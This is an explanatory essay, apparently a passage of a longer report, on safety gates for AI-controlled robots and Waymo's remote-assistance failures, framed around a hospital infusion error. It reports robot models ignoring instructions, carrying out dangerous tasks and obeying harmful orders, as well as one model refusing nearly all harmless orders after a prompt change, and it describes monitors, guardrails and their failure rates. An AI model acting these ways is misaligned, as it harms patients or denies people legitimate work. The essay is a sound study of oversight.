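OpenVLA's internal activations also contain information about the new target. Jin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them, and it could identify the target even when the answer depended on the picture. This doesn't explain why the information has so little effect on the movement, but one plausible reason is the training. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most VLAs learn by imitating human demonstrations. If one kind of scene nearly always goes with the same task in those demonstrations, a model can learn to predict the movement from the picture and largely ignore the words.

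These results don't mean that the robot reaches for the wrong object 93% of the time, because two objects can lie in similar directions and one small movement may not matter. Jin and colleagues therefore also checked where the hand was heading in the harder test. A version of OpenVLA trained on similar tasks moved more towards the right object in 54.5% of cases and more towards the wrong one in 28.5%, with the other 17.0% unclear. But a robot that ignored the new instruction could get a similar score if it usually moved in the new target's direction anyway.

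Longer runs suggest that this happens. In 300 pairs of 20-step runs, the arm approached the new target in 69.7% of runs when the instruction asked for it, and in 79.7% when the instruction asked for the original object.

Other models respond more to the instruction. Octo, another open model from 2024, changed its movement in 42.7% of the cases where the instruction named a different object. But in the harder test, it moved towards the right object in 57.2% of cases, only slightly more often than OpenVLA, and towards the wrong one in 39.3%.

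OpenVLA also moved when it should have stayed still. Jin and colleagues replaced valid instructions with 1,800 invalid ones that were blank, asked for something impossible or told the robot not to act. In 92.7% of cases, the robot's movement stayed within the threshold of its original movement. They call this blind execution. For instructions such as "do not pick up the black bowl", the rate was 93.2%.

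### How VISA checks a movement

Jin and colleagues then built VISA, a confirmation gate between the VLA and the arm. It has three steps and doesn't change the VLA.

In the first step, Qwen2.5-VL uses the picture and the instruction to fill in a short form, or schema. The form records the target, whether it exists, which actions the instruction allows or blocks, the next action, and whether to proceed. If the instruction is "pick up the red mug" and there is no mug on the table, the form lists the target as "red mug", its existence as "false", and the decision as "defer".

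In the second step, the admissibility test, a program reads the form and passes the VLA's movement to the arm unchanged if the robot is able and permitted to carry out the instruction. Otherwise the gate sends the arm no movement and returns a reason.

The third step checks the direction of the movement. Let v be the direction in which the hand is about to move, p_e the hand's position, p_t the position of the right target and p_w the position of the wrong one. The program calculates two cosines:

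c_t = cos(v, p_t − p_e) and c_w = cos(v, p_w − p_e).

A cosine is 1 if the hand is moving straight toward the object, 0 if it is moving at a right angle to that direction and −1 if it is moving directly away. The movement passes if c_t is larger than c_w by more than a set margin. If c_w is larger by more than the margin, the gate flags a wrong target. If the difference is within the margin, the gate flags the movement as ambiguous.

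Suppose the hand is at (0, 0), the ramekin is at (20, 20) and the black bowl is at (20, −20), in centimetres as seen from above. The instruction asks for the ramekin, and the VLA proposes the movement (3, 1). The cosines are

c_t = (3 × 20 + 1 × 20) / (√10 × √800) = 80 / 89.4 = 0.89

c_w = (3 × 20 − 1 × 20) / (√10 × √800) = 40 / 89.4 = 0.45.

The difference is 0.45 (from the unrounded values), so with a margin of 0.1 the movement passes. If the VLA had proposed (3, −1), the two cosines would swap and the gate would flag a wrong target. If it had proposed moving straight ahead, both cosines would be 0.71 and the result would be ambiguous.

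This example is easy because the two objects are 90 degrees apart as seen from the hand. The two directions differed by more than 45 degrees in only 44 of the 600 cases with a different named object. If they differ by 30 degrees, even a perfectly aimed movement gives cosines of 1 and 0.87, a difference of 0.13. The margin then has to be small, so a slight wobble can change the result. The program also needs the positions of both objects, which the simulator supplies exactly but a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

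VISA would not have protected Mr. Brandt. The arm was moving towards bed 4, as instructed, so the movement would have passed all three steps. A robot would need both this kind of check and a wristband scan.

### What VISA caught and missed

VISA cut blind execution from 92.7% to 2.8% on the 1,800 invalid instructions. Jin and colleagues had built those instructions from a few templates, so they also wrote 300 invalid instructions in freer wording. For comparison, they asked Qwen to choose one of five answers, such as "allow" or "hold", without filling in a form.

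| Measure | Simple question | VISA | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid instructions from templates that the check stopped | 40.7% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Invalid instructions in freer wording that the check stopped | 87.0% | 78.0% | 100% |
| Normal instructions that the check passed | 98.2% | 94.0% | 92.2% |

The form helps most with prohibitions. In a separate test, the simple question stopped none of the instructions that began with "do not", while VISA stopped them all. VISA is less reliable when the wording is unclear. It stopped only 51.7% of the instructions that could refer to several objects, and the same share of those that contradicted themselves. Together, the two checks stopped all 300 freely worded instructions, so they missed different errors, unlike two nurses who both misread a look-alike label.

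VISA wrongly blocked 36 of 600 normal instructions. All 36 were about drawers or cabinets, and VISA blocked more than a quarter of the normal instructions of that kind. The false alarm rate also depended heavily on the prompt. VISA passed only 13.3% of normal instructions with the first prompt, and 94.0% after the researchers adapted the prompt to these tasks. A hospital would probably have to adapt it to its own tasks too. Even with the better prompt, if 1 instruction in 100 were invalid, only about 1 in 7 stops would be for an invalid instruction.

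A robot still needs a correct movement after a wrong one is flagged. In an extended version of VISA, the program generates several candidate movements and uses the best one that passes the direction test. It found a suitable movement in 93.8% of the cases with a different named object. All of these movements headed for the right object according to the direction test, which was guaranteed because the same test selected them. A separate measure showed a more modest improvement, with the arm approaching the wrong object in 60% of 100-step runs, down from 72%.

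Jin and colleagues also ran a ten-trial pilot in which the simulated arm had to pick up an object. It lifted the right object seven times without help, eight times with corrections based on VISA and nine times with a generic correction method. A difference of one trial means little in so small a test. The arm never touched a wrong object even without help, so the pilot couldn't show whether VISA prevents that mistake.

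### Checks for failure and danger

Some gates instead check whether a movement is likely to fail. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores movements in groups of five before the robot carries them out. If a group scores too low, the VLA has to propose another. To train the check, the researchers collected about 1.28 million such groups from a simulated robot's practice runs and used another model to estimate whether each had improved the robot's chances of success. The estimates included a penalty for groups shortly before a failure such as a collision or a dropped object.

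On test data, the check let through 2.0% of the bad groups and rejected 4.9% of the good ones. Average success in simulation rose from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several proposals brought no consistent improvement, so the scores seem useful. Each check took about 0.18 seconds. The VLA also took time to make new proposals, so the average time per step rose from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds.

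The robot still failed most of its tasks, partly because a check can't help if the VLA never proposes a good movement. After five rejected proposals, the robot carries out the one with the highest predicted value. This rule keeps the arm moving, which is acceptable when it is stacking blocks in a simulator. The same rule would be dangerous for an infusion pump, which could start after five failed checks.

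A different approach is to check the whole plan against written rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always happen, what must eventually happen and in what order. A hospital could require the record numbers to match before the pump starts:

(not start) until match.

A language model adapts general safety rules to the scene, and a program then tests the plan against them. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner has to make a new plan. The program's logic is exact, but a plan would still pass if the robot used an outdated bed list to set "match" to true.

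*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a check that runs later, before each action. A model that processes images and text takes the robot's recent actions and the current scene as input, and writes the safety rules as short pieces of code. A program runs the code, and the check can block the action or make the robot plan again.

Whether an action is dangerous often depends on the objects involved. In *HAZARDARENA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need much the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They trained VLAs only on the safe tasks, but the VLAs also carried out the dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, with harmless stand-ins for anything hazardous, a VLA called π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

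Chen and colleagues then tested a safety layer in which a separate model, Qwen3-VL-32B, checks the instruction and the scene at the start of the task and about every 20 steps after that. If the model classifies the task as unsafe, the robot holds still.

| Type of danger | Dangerous tasks flagged | Safe tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
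| Injury to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food contamination | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Damage to or loss of property | 0% | 0% |

The model detected a metal object near a power socket but missed every threat to property, such as throwing away a wallet or ring. The movement is the same as for throwing away rubbish, and the harm depends on what the object is worth to its owner. Giving an infusion to the wrong patient is similar. Hanging a bag on a pole looks equally safe whoever's name is on the bag, so checking for danger can't replace checking identity.

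Training can reduce the problem. After Chen and colleagues added training examples in which the robot turns back before doing something dangerous, the real arm completed 0.4% of dangerous tasks, down from 39.6%, and it completed safe tasks no less often. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and the dangerous task looked nearly alike, as they would with two patients who have similar infusion bags.

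In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found that checks limited to the instruction's text mostly miss harm that is implied but not stated.

### False alarms and delay on harmless tasks

A safety check also has to let ordinary work continue. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six checks on 300 harmless household tasks in a simulated home, with GPT-4o as the planner. Without a check, the robot completed 64.8% of the tasks.

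The false alarm rates ranged from 1.7% to 91.0%. The lowest rate was for Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, when it checked the instruction and the picture before planning began. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to each action, stopped 3.4% of the tasks, and the robot still completed 63.8%. With RoboSafe, which had the highest rate, the robot completed only 11.3% of the tasks, so a nurse working with it would soon switch the check off.

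Adding a picture can reduce a safety check's false alarms, but sometimes the check also misses more dangerous tasks. When Llama Guard checked the finished plan, adding a picture cut its false-alarm rate from 21.7% to 11.7%. In HazardArena, adding the picture to the text cut the safety layer's false-alarm rate from 25.0% to 13.8%, but the share of dangerous tasks it caught also fell, from 91.6% to 83.3%.

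The checks also differed greatly in speed. One value in the table's last column is below 1 because the column includes tasks that a check stopped early.

| Check | How it decides | Its own processing time per task | Total time compared with no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | close to zero | 1.03 times |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | One call to a specially trained model per check | 0.12 to 0.60 seconds | 0.96 to 1.15 times |
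| RoboGuard | A language model adapts formal rules to the scene | 7.59 seconds | 2.77 times |
| MADRA | Several language models debate the instruction | 9.72 seconds | 2.67 times |
| RoboSafe | A model reasons about every action | 22.81 seconds | 4.45 times |

Whether such a delay matters depends on when it occurs. Waiting 7.6 seconds before starting a pump is no worse than waiting for someone to read a wristband, but a check that slow would be useless while a robot's arm is holding a slipping bag. Li and colleagues warn that even a correct intervention can come too late when a robot has to react within milliseconds. Slow checks are therefore better suited to a few important moments than to every movement.

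### Grip, force and the rest of the task

VISA's direction test uses only three of the seven numbers that describe a movement, ignoring the hand's rotation and the gripper's state. It also doesn't check whether the grip will hold, how hard the hand will press or what the arm may hit. A robot could move towards the right infusion pole and still pull out another patient's line on the way.

Moving in the right direction is also not enough to complete a task. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues overrode the VLA so that the hand always moved towards the right object. The hand's average final distance from the object fell by nearly 90%, but the robot completed none of the five tasks, which also required it to grasp the object, lift it and put it in the right place.

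Even Pre-VLA's 2% miss rate adds up over a long task. If a run contained 20 bad groups of movements and the misses were unrelated, at least one would pass the check in about a third of runs. Li and colleagues also note that an early error can affect everything that follows. For example, if the robot picks up the wrong bag at the pharmacy, it can make every later movement towards the right bed correctly and still deliver the wrong bag.

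Much of this evidence comes from simulation. The studies by Jin and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues relied mainly on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and the comparison of false alarms used a simulated home. HazardArena included trials on a real robot arm, but they tested the effect of training, not the safety layer. In simulation, object positions are known and the lighting is constant, so the checks may do worse on a hospital ward.

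Many of the models are also old by late 2026 standards. OpenVLA, Octo and GPT-4o all date from 2024, and the figure of about 7% applies only to OpenVLA. Newer VLAs may follow instructions much more closely. A hospital could check this before buying a robot, because the fixed-picture test doesn't require the arm to move. Staff could photograph two neighbouring beds, change the patient's name in the instruction and see whether the proposed movement changes.

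## Driverless taxis that ask a person to confirm

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses a confirmation gate on public roads every day. When one of its cars encounters something ambiguous, it can send a question to a person and wait for the answer. This went wrong in different ways in two incidents about three weeks apart. In San Francisco, people answered too slowly and cars sat stopped in the road. In Austin, a person answered wrongly and a car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

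### How a car gets an answer

Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, described the company's Remote Assistance service in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). The car's software sends a request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get round an obstacle. The agent supplies a fact or suggests a path, then returns to a shared pool to await a request from another car, and nobody watches a particular car between requests.

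Waymo's agents don't steer the cars, although the company has a tool that would let a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. By February 2026, staff had used it only in training. The car's software decides whether to follow an agent's advice. In one Waymo video, an agent suggests a route and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to cross it.

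Cars may send a request as an extra precaution even when the software could confidently proceed. The letter gives no numerical trigger comparable to the conformal thresholds in robot research.

### What Waymo disclosed and what it withheld

About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in the Philippines.

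Waymo reports that a signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a human agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. It says the whole exchange, including the time the agent needs to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Markey's office, criticises the longer signal delay and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's agents don't drive, and an extra tenth of a second hardly matters if a person then takes several seconds to answer. The slowest answers matter much more. Markey had asked for worst-case delays, but Waymo gave only medians and an average, which might not show that a few cars waited ten minutes.

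McNamara also wrote that the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. This is plausible, because a delivery van that blocks the lane may drive off. But if the fleet sent 10,000 requests a day and the cars resolved 90% of them, people would still answer 1,000.

Those numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to say how often its cars ask for help or how often an answer changes what a car does. It also withheld its ratio of cars to human agents, its operating manuals and its records of incidents that an agent's advice contributed to, saying competitors could use them. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often people help their vehicles. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate a catch rate or a false alarm rate.

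Waymo says it scores agents on correctness and handling time, reviews a sample of their work and immediately suspends an agent's certificate after a mistake until the agent retrains. An outside auditor confirmed in 2025 that the programme followed an industry code of practice. But the letter doesn't include the agents' error rate, and scoring them on speed may encourage hasty answers.

### The San Francisco power cut

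On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator most of the times below. Information about the ambulance and the city's reports comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

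| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals went dark |
| About 3 pm | Waymo began calling cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rose far above the usual number, and answers slowed down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance set out, met a stationary Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its taxi service |
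| 6 to 8 pm | The city received the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. A car could stop more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco explains, so some reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars were stranded. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, 63 by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's count, people had to fetch the car.

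The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Some stops had other causes, such as a traffic jam, so dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate.

In city records, SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car fully blocked a street that firefighters needed to reach a fire, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFMTA warns that staff kept these records to run services, not to measure the effect of driverless cars. It believes that the records miss many incidents, but also that harm from the cars is hard to separate from harm from the power cut.

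Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Each car followed its instructions, but too many of them needed an answer at once.

### Why the queue grew

Waymo has not published the number of requests, so the figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose all 70 agents are free to answer and each question takes 30 seconds. Together they answer 140 questions a minute. If the cars send 100 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If they send 300, the queue grows by 160 every minute. In general, with r requests a minute, n agents and t minutes per answer, the queue grows each minute by

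r − n/t.

After five minutes, 800 cars are waiting, and the next car to request confirmation will wait nearly six minutes. The table shows how much each remedy would help.

| Change | Requests a minute | Answers a minute | Growth of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 140 | 160 a minute |
| Twice as many agents | 300 | 280 | 20 a minute |
| 15 seconds per answer | 300 | 280 | 20 a minute |
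| 60% fewer questions | 120 | 140 | none |

Neither doubling the staff nor halving the time per answer would quite be enough, and halving the time would probably also lead to more mistakes. Asking fewer questions would solve the problem with the same 70 people.

A real queue would eventually stop growing, because a car that is already waiting presumably doesn't ask again. Even if all 829 cars in the area had been waiting at once, the agents in this example would have answered them in about six minutes. Some cars blocked the road for much longer, perhaps because answers took more than 30 seconds, many agents were busy with other cities or other types of question, or cars were stuck in traffic after getting their answer. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked the streets.

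On an ordinary day, a large pool of human agents works well because the cars' questions have unrelated causes, such as a fallen branch on one street and a double-parked lorry across town. During a power cut, hundreds of cars send the same question in the same hour. The stopped cars then slow the traffic around them, which may lead to more questions.

The order in which agents answer can matter too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the company's cars were blocking others. If five cars are stuck behind one, the agents should answer the front car first, but a system that treats every car separately can't take this into account. Smith, who has studied the driverless-car industry, speculates that poor sorting of requests made the delays worse than the shortage of agents alone would have. Waymo later told the supervisors that it had created a system for putting urgent problems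 first.

### Waymo relaxes the check

Three days after the power cut, Waymo said that it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new and would now adapt them to a larger fleet. Its staff can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and request confirmation less often. Staff also get an internal alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase.

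Marking the area lets people answer a shared question once instead of hundreds of times. But a wrong entry could affect every car in the area, whereas a wrong answer to one car's question affects only that car.

The safety of relaxing the check depends on how often agents had told a car not to cross. If they did so once in 10,000 questions, the check mostly caused delay, but if they did so once in 50, it was preventing mistakes that the cars must now avoid without it. Waymo did not give this rate in its filing or its blog post.

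At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for emergencies. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo manager, Chinmay Jain, told supervisors the company could make more agents available as demand rose. Jain also said that having agents in the Philippines had made no difference during the power cut. Another manager, Sam Cooper, could not say how many people Waymo had added to handle surges.

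### A wrong answer in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the second failure in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus stopped on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop.

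The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the agent answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus while the Waymo car was stopped. There was no crash.

The NTSB's preliminary account gives the order of events, partly from video, but doesn't explain why the agent answered "No" or what the car would have done without an answer. The agent may have misread a clear picture, seen a poor or outdated one, or misunderstood the question. When the NTSB published the account in March 2026, it had not yet determined the probable cause and was also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one two days after this one. Markey's staff ask whether the agent had a US driving licence.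 The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines can't explain this case.

In the hospital example, the robot was about to give Mr. Brandt the wrong drug, and a check could have prevented it. Here the car had already done the right thing, and the check undid it. The question's wording may have contributed to the error, because it combined two facts. The agent's "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car had no way to tell which.

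Waymo and the other companies had assured Markey that their vehicles can reject bad advice, but his staff say the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance may still be true of some kinds of advice. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the software can refuse. If the agent wrongly says that the bus's signals are off, the car can drive on without detecting an obstacle. To reject that answer, the software would have to give more weight to its own reading of the lights than to the agent's answer.

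Even a small error rate would produce regular violations. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said its cars safely pass through thousands of encounters with school buses a week, according to Education Week (2026). If agents were asked a question in 1,000 of those encounters each week and wrongly answered "No" to one in 1,000, one car a week would drive off when it should have stayed. Agents may also tire of routine questions, as programmers do with permission prompts, though nothing published about the Austin case shows that they did.

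### The recall and the violations that followed

By January 2026, Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia passed a stopped school bus. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

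Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault and no collisions. It corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered the correction sufficient and refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

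The agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing the correction. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction had solved the problem and look for the causes of later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the correction. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Bot Mutiny's report on the query (2026) notes that it is not a finding against Waymo.

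Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. The absence of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car that passes a bus is cited only if a camera or a police officer records it.

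NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after the correction is also weaker evidence against the correction than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the query began almost a year after the correction. Most incidents could therefore fall in the longer, later period even if the correction had greatly reduced their rate. The later incidents do show that the violations continued. Their causes also matter, because a correction to the car's software can't prevent a human agent from answering "No".

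Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### When waiting is not safe

Engineers usually treat stopping as the safe choice for a machine in doubt. That was true in Austin, where the car could have waited in front of the bus for another minute and delayed only the drivers behind it. But at a dark junction in San Francisco, waiting for an answer helped block the street.

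The recalled software had the opposite fault. When the car was beside a school bus, it gave too much weight to the harm a standing car can do. The harm done by waiting depends on where the car is and who needs to get past, so applying one rule everywhere will sometimes give the wrong result.

Smith wants a minimum standard for the condition a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. By Smith's reasoning, a car that pauses in a moving lane where a human driver would not is arguably less automated than its maker claims. Other companies describe different defaults. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that if one of Aurora's driverless trucks gets no answer, it should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and takes cars out of service if necessary.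 These are the companies' own descriptions, and pulling over would be difficult on city streets already full of traffic.

Waymo waited nearly an hour after the surge began before it suspended its service. Cooper told the supervisors that the company had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Suspending service earlier would have meant fewer cars in the queue, but it would have left some passengers stranded in a blackout.

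When a car gets stuck, the people it is blocking need to reach someone who can move it. From 1 July 2026, California law requires operators to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told supervisors that even when firefighters get through, the remote operator sometimes can't move the car, so the crew has to.

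## Designing a confirmation gate for a robot

The robot that gave Mr. Brandt the wrong infusion needs a gate between hanging the bag and starting the pump. Researchers have tested several parts of such a gate on nurses, doctors and software agents. It is uncertain how far the results apply to a robot, so the table gives the basis for each choice.

| Decision | Choice for the infusion robot | Basis |
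|---|---|---|
| Which actions to hold | A written list that includes every pump start | Proposal, because automatic detection works only in narrow simulated tests |
| When to check | When the harm prevented outweighs the cost of checking | Arithmetic with estimated inputs |
| What to compare | The record numbers on the wristband, the bag and the order, plus the patient's spoken name | Hospital rules and studies of barcode scanning |
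| Who judges | Code compares the numbers, and a nurse handles the rest | Studies of hospital staff |
| At what moment | After hanging the bag, immediately before starting the pump | Reasoning from wrong-side nerve blocks |
| If nobody answers | The pump stays off and the request goes to the next person | Proposal |
| How to detect ritual | Planted errors, answer times and override rates | Experiments outside hospitals |

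### What hospital robots can do now

AI models still fail at most hospital chores, even in simulation. In November 2026, Jena and colleagues tested three models on five-step chores. The models chose ready-made skills such as "pick" or "push pole", and a separate controller moved the robot. Only 2 of 15 runs completed all five steps, both on a chore that involved counting surgical instruments.

In the infusion round, all three models reached a bay with an alarm but failed to push the drip stand to within 10 cm of its mark, missing by 52 to 89 cm. No run got as far as choosing a bag, so nobody yet knows how often these models would pick the look-alike with another patient's record number.

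*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) describes a second benchmark, which tested whether 72 language models would refuse 270 harmful orders for a robot in a simulated patient room. Another model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, 54.4% did, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. Most model families obeyed certain kinds of orders more often than others, including orders to change the settings of medical devices.

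One order was for the robot to give patient A the medication labelled for patient B. Mr. Brandt's case was similar, except that the nurse's order was harmless and the robot carried it out on the wrong man. A model that refused every harmful order would therefore still have started his pump.

The results are still a reason not to rely on the model to restrain itself. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 worst models, and their average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one of these models refused 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7.0%. Medical training didn't reliably help either, since only 7 of 14 medically trained models did better than their general-purpose counterparts. The infusion robot's gate should therefore be a lock on the pump that the model can't open.

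### Which actions to hold

Ideally, a robot would recognise an irreversible action by itself. *REVERSAL-BENCH* divides irreversible events in robot work into five classes:

- An object falls out of the robot's reach.
- The robot permanently damages its own joints.
- An object lands in a gap that neither of two arms can reach.
- A material changes for good, as when loose grains scatter.
- The robot does things in the wrong order, such as taping a box shut before filling it.

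None of the classes covers a drug in the wrong patient's blood, though a dropped infusion bag fits the first. In the benchmark, a state is recoverable if the robot can get back to where the task began. Mr. Brandt's infusion could therefore count as reversible, because the robot can stop the pump, take down the bag and return to the door.

The benchmark's labels also depend on simulation. The program saves the state of the simulated world, searches for a way back and restores the saved state, which a hospital can't do with a patient. When the researchers asked an off-the-shelf vision-language model to judge recoverability from camera pictures, it scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the same model's internal features scored above 0.95, but such classifiers failed on tasks very different from those they were trained on.

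Even an accurate detector can predict a failure too late to prevent it. In one test, a cube was already sliding towards the edge of a table. The detector predicted the falls almost perfectly, but in one of the harder settings the cube fell in 95% of runs, with or without a safety system, because the arm couldn't reach round to stop it.

A hospital would do better to write the list itself. It could start with starting a pump, giving an injection, disconnecting a line and discarding a specimen. Actions that nobody has listed are harder to handle. Holding all of them would cause many needless stops, as a similar default did in the radiology study. One compromise is to hold an unlisted action until a member of staff has classified it, but only if the action touches a patient or a device connected to one.

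### When a check pays

A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of checking plus the expected cost of false stops:

p·s·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B.

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, s is the catch rate, L is the loss from a wrong action, c is the cost of one check, f is the false alarm rate, and B is the cost of a false stop. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is wrong, the check catches 90% of wrong actions and stops 5% of right ones, each check costs €2, and each false stop costs €20.

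If a wrong infusion causes a loss of €100,000, the left side is 0.001 × 0.9 × 100,000 = €90. The right side is 2 + 0.999 × 0.05 × 20, or about €3, so the check is worthwhile. If the robot is delivering a pillow and a mistake costs €10, the left side is less than one cent and the robot should deliver it without checking. The two sides are equal at a loss of about €3,300.

These inputs are invented, and p is the hardest to estimate. The designer can instead calculate how small p would have to be for the check to no longer be worthwhile. For the infusion, that threshold is about 1 in 30,000. A hospital should keep the check unless it can show that p is lower than that for its robot.

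The catch rate must refer to the errors this robot makes, so a check that relies on the same outdated bed list as the robot would not be justified, however large the potential loss.

The rule compares checking with acting unchecked, but the robot could also hand the job to a nurse immediately. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AMV-Guard, a gate for software agents that act on stored information, which includes this kind of option. In the paper's example, a customer's address from sixty days ago is good enough for posting routine documents, but the agent should confirm it before sending something valuable. Likewise, stored information that Mrs. Lind is in bed 4 may be good enough for delivering a pillow but not for delivering a drug.

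AMV-Guard uses the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory. A check has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does next. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, as the possible loss grows, the best choice changes from acting without a check to checking first, and then to declining without a check. Declining eventually becomes the best choice because an imperfect check leaves some risk even when it finds a match.

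The table applies their reasoning to the numbers above, assuming that handing the job to a nurse costs €20 and that the nurse makes no mistakes.

| Loss from a wrong action | Expected cost of acting unchecked | Expected cost of checking first | Expected cost of handing over at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €0.01 | €3 | €20 |
| €100,000 | €100 | €13 | €20 |
| €200,000 | €200 | €23 | €20 |

For losses above about €170,000, handing over to a nurse is cheapest if the nurse makes no mistakes. But nurses do make mistakes, and if one gave the wrong infusion once in 10,000 times, handing over the most dangerous drug would cost about €40 and checking first about €24. A better check, with a catch rate of 99%, would raise the threshold to about €1.7 million, again assuming the nurse makes no mistakes.

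Wang and colleagues tested their gate on simulated software tools. When they changed only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the stored information the same, the gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. The gate let no harmful high-loss actions through, whereas a version that ignored the loss let through 64.2% of them.

In the main test, AMV-Guard also let no harmful action through and spent 33.9% less on checks than a simpler version with the same information. In a second set of tools, where the researchers transferred only the core of the method, the gate let through 15.8% of unsafe actions and carried out only 70.5% of safe ones. A hospital should therefore expect to measure the error rates again on its own wards.

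### What to compare

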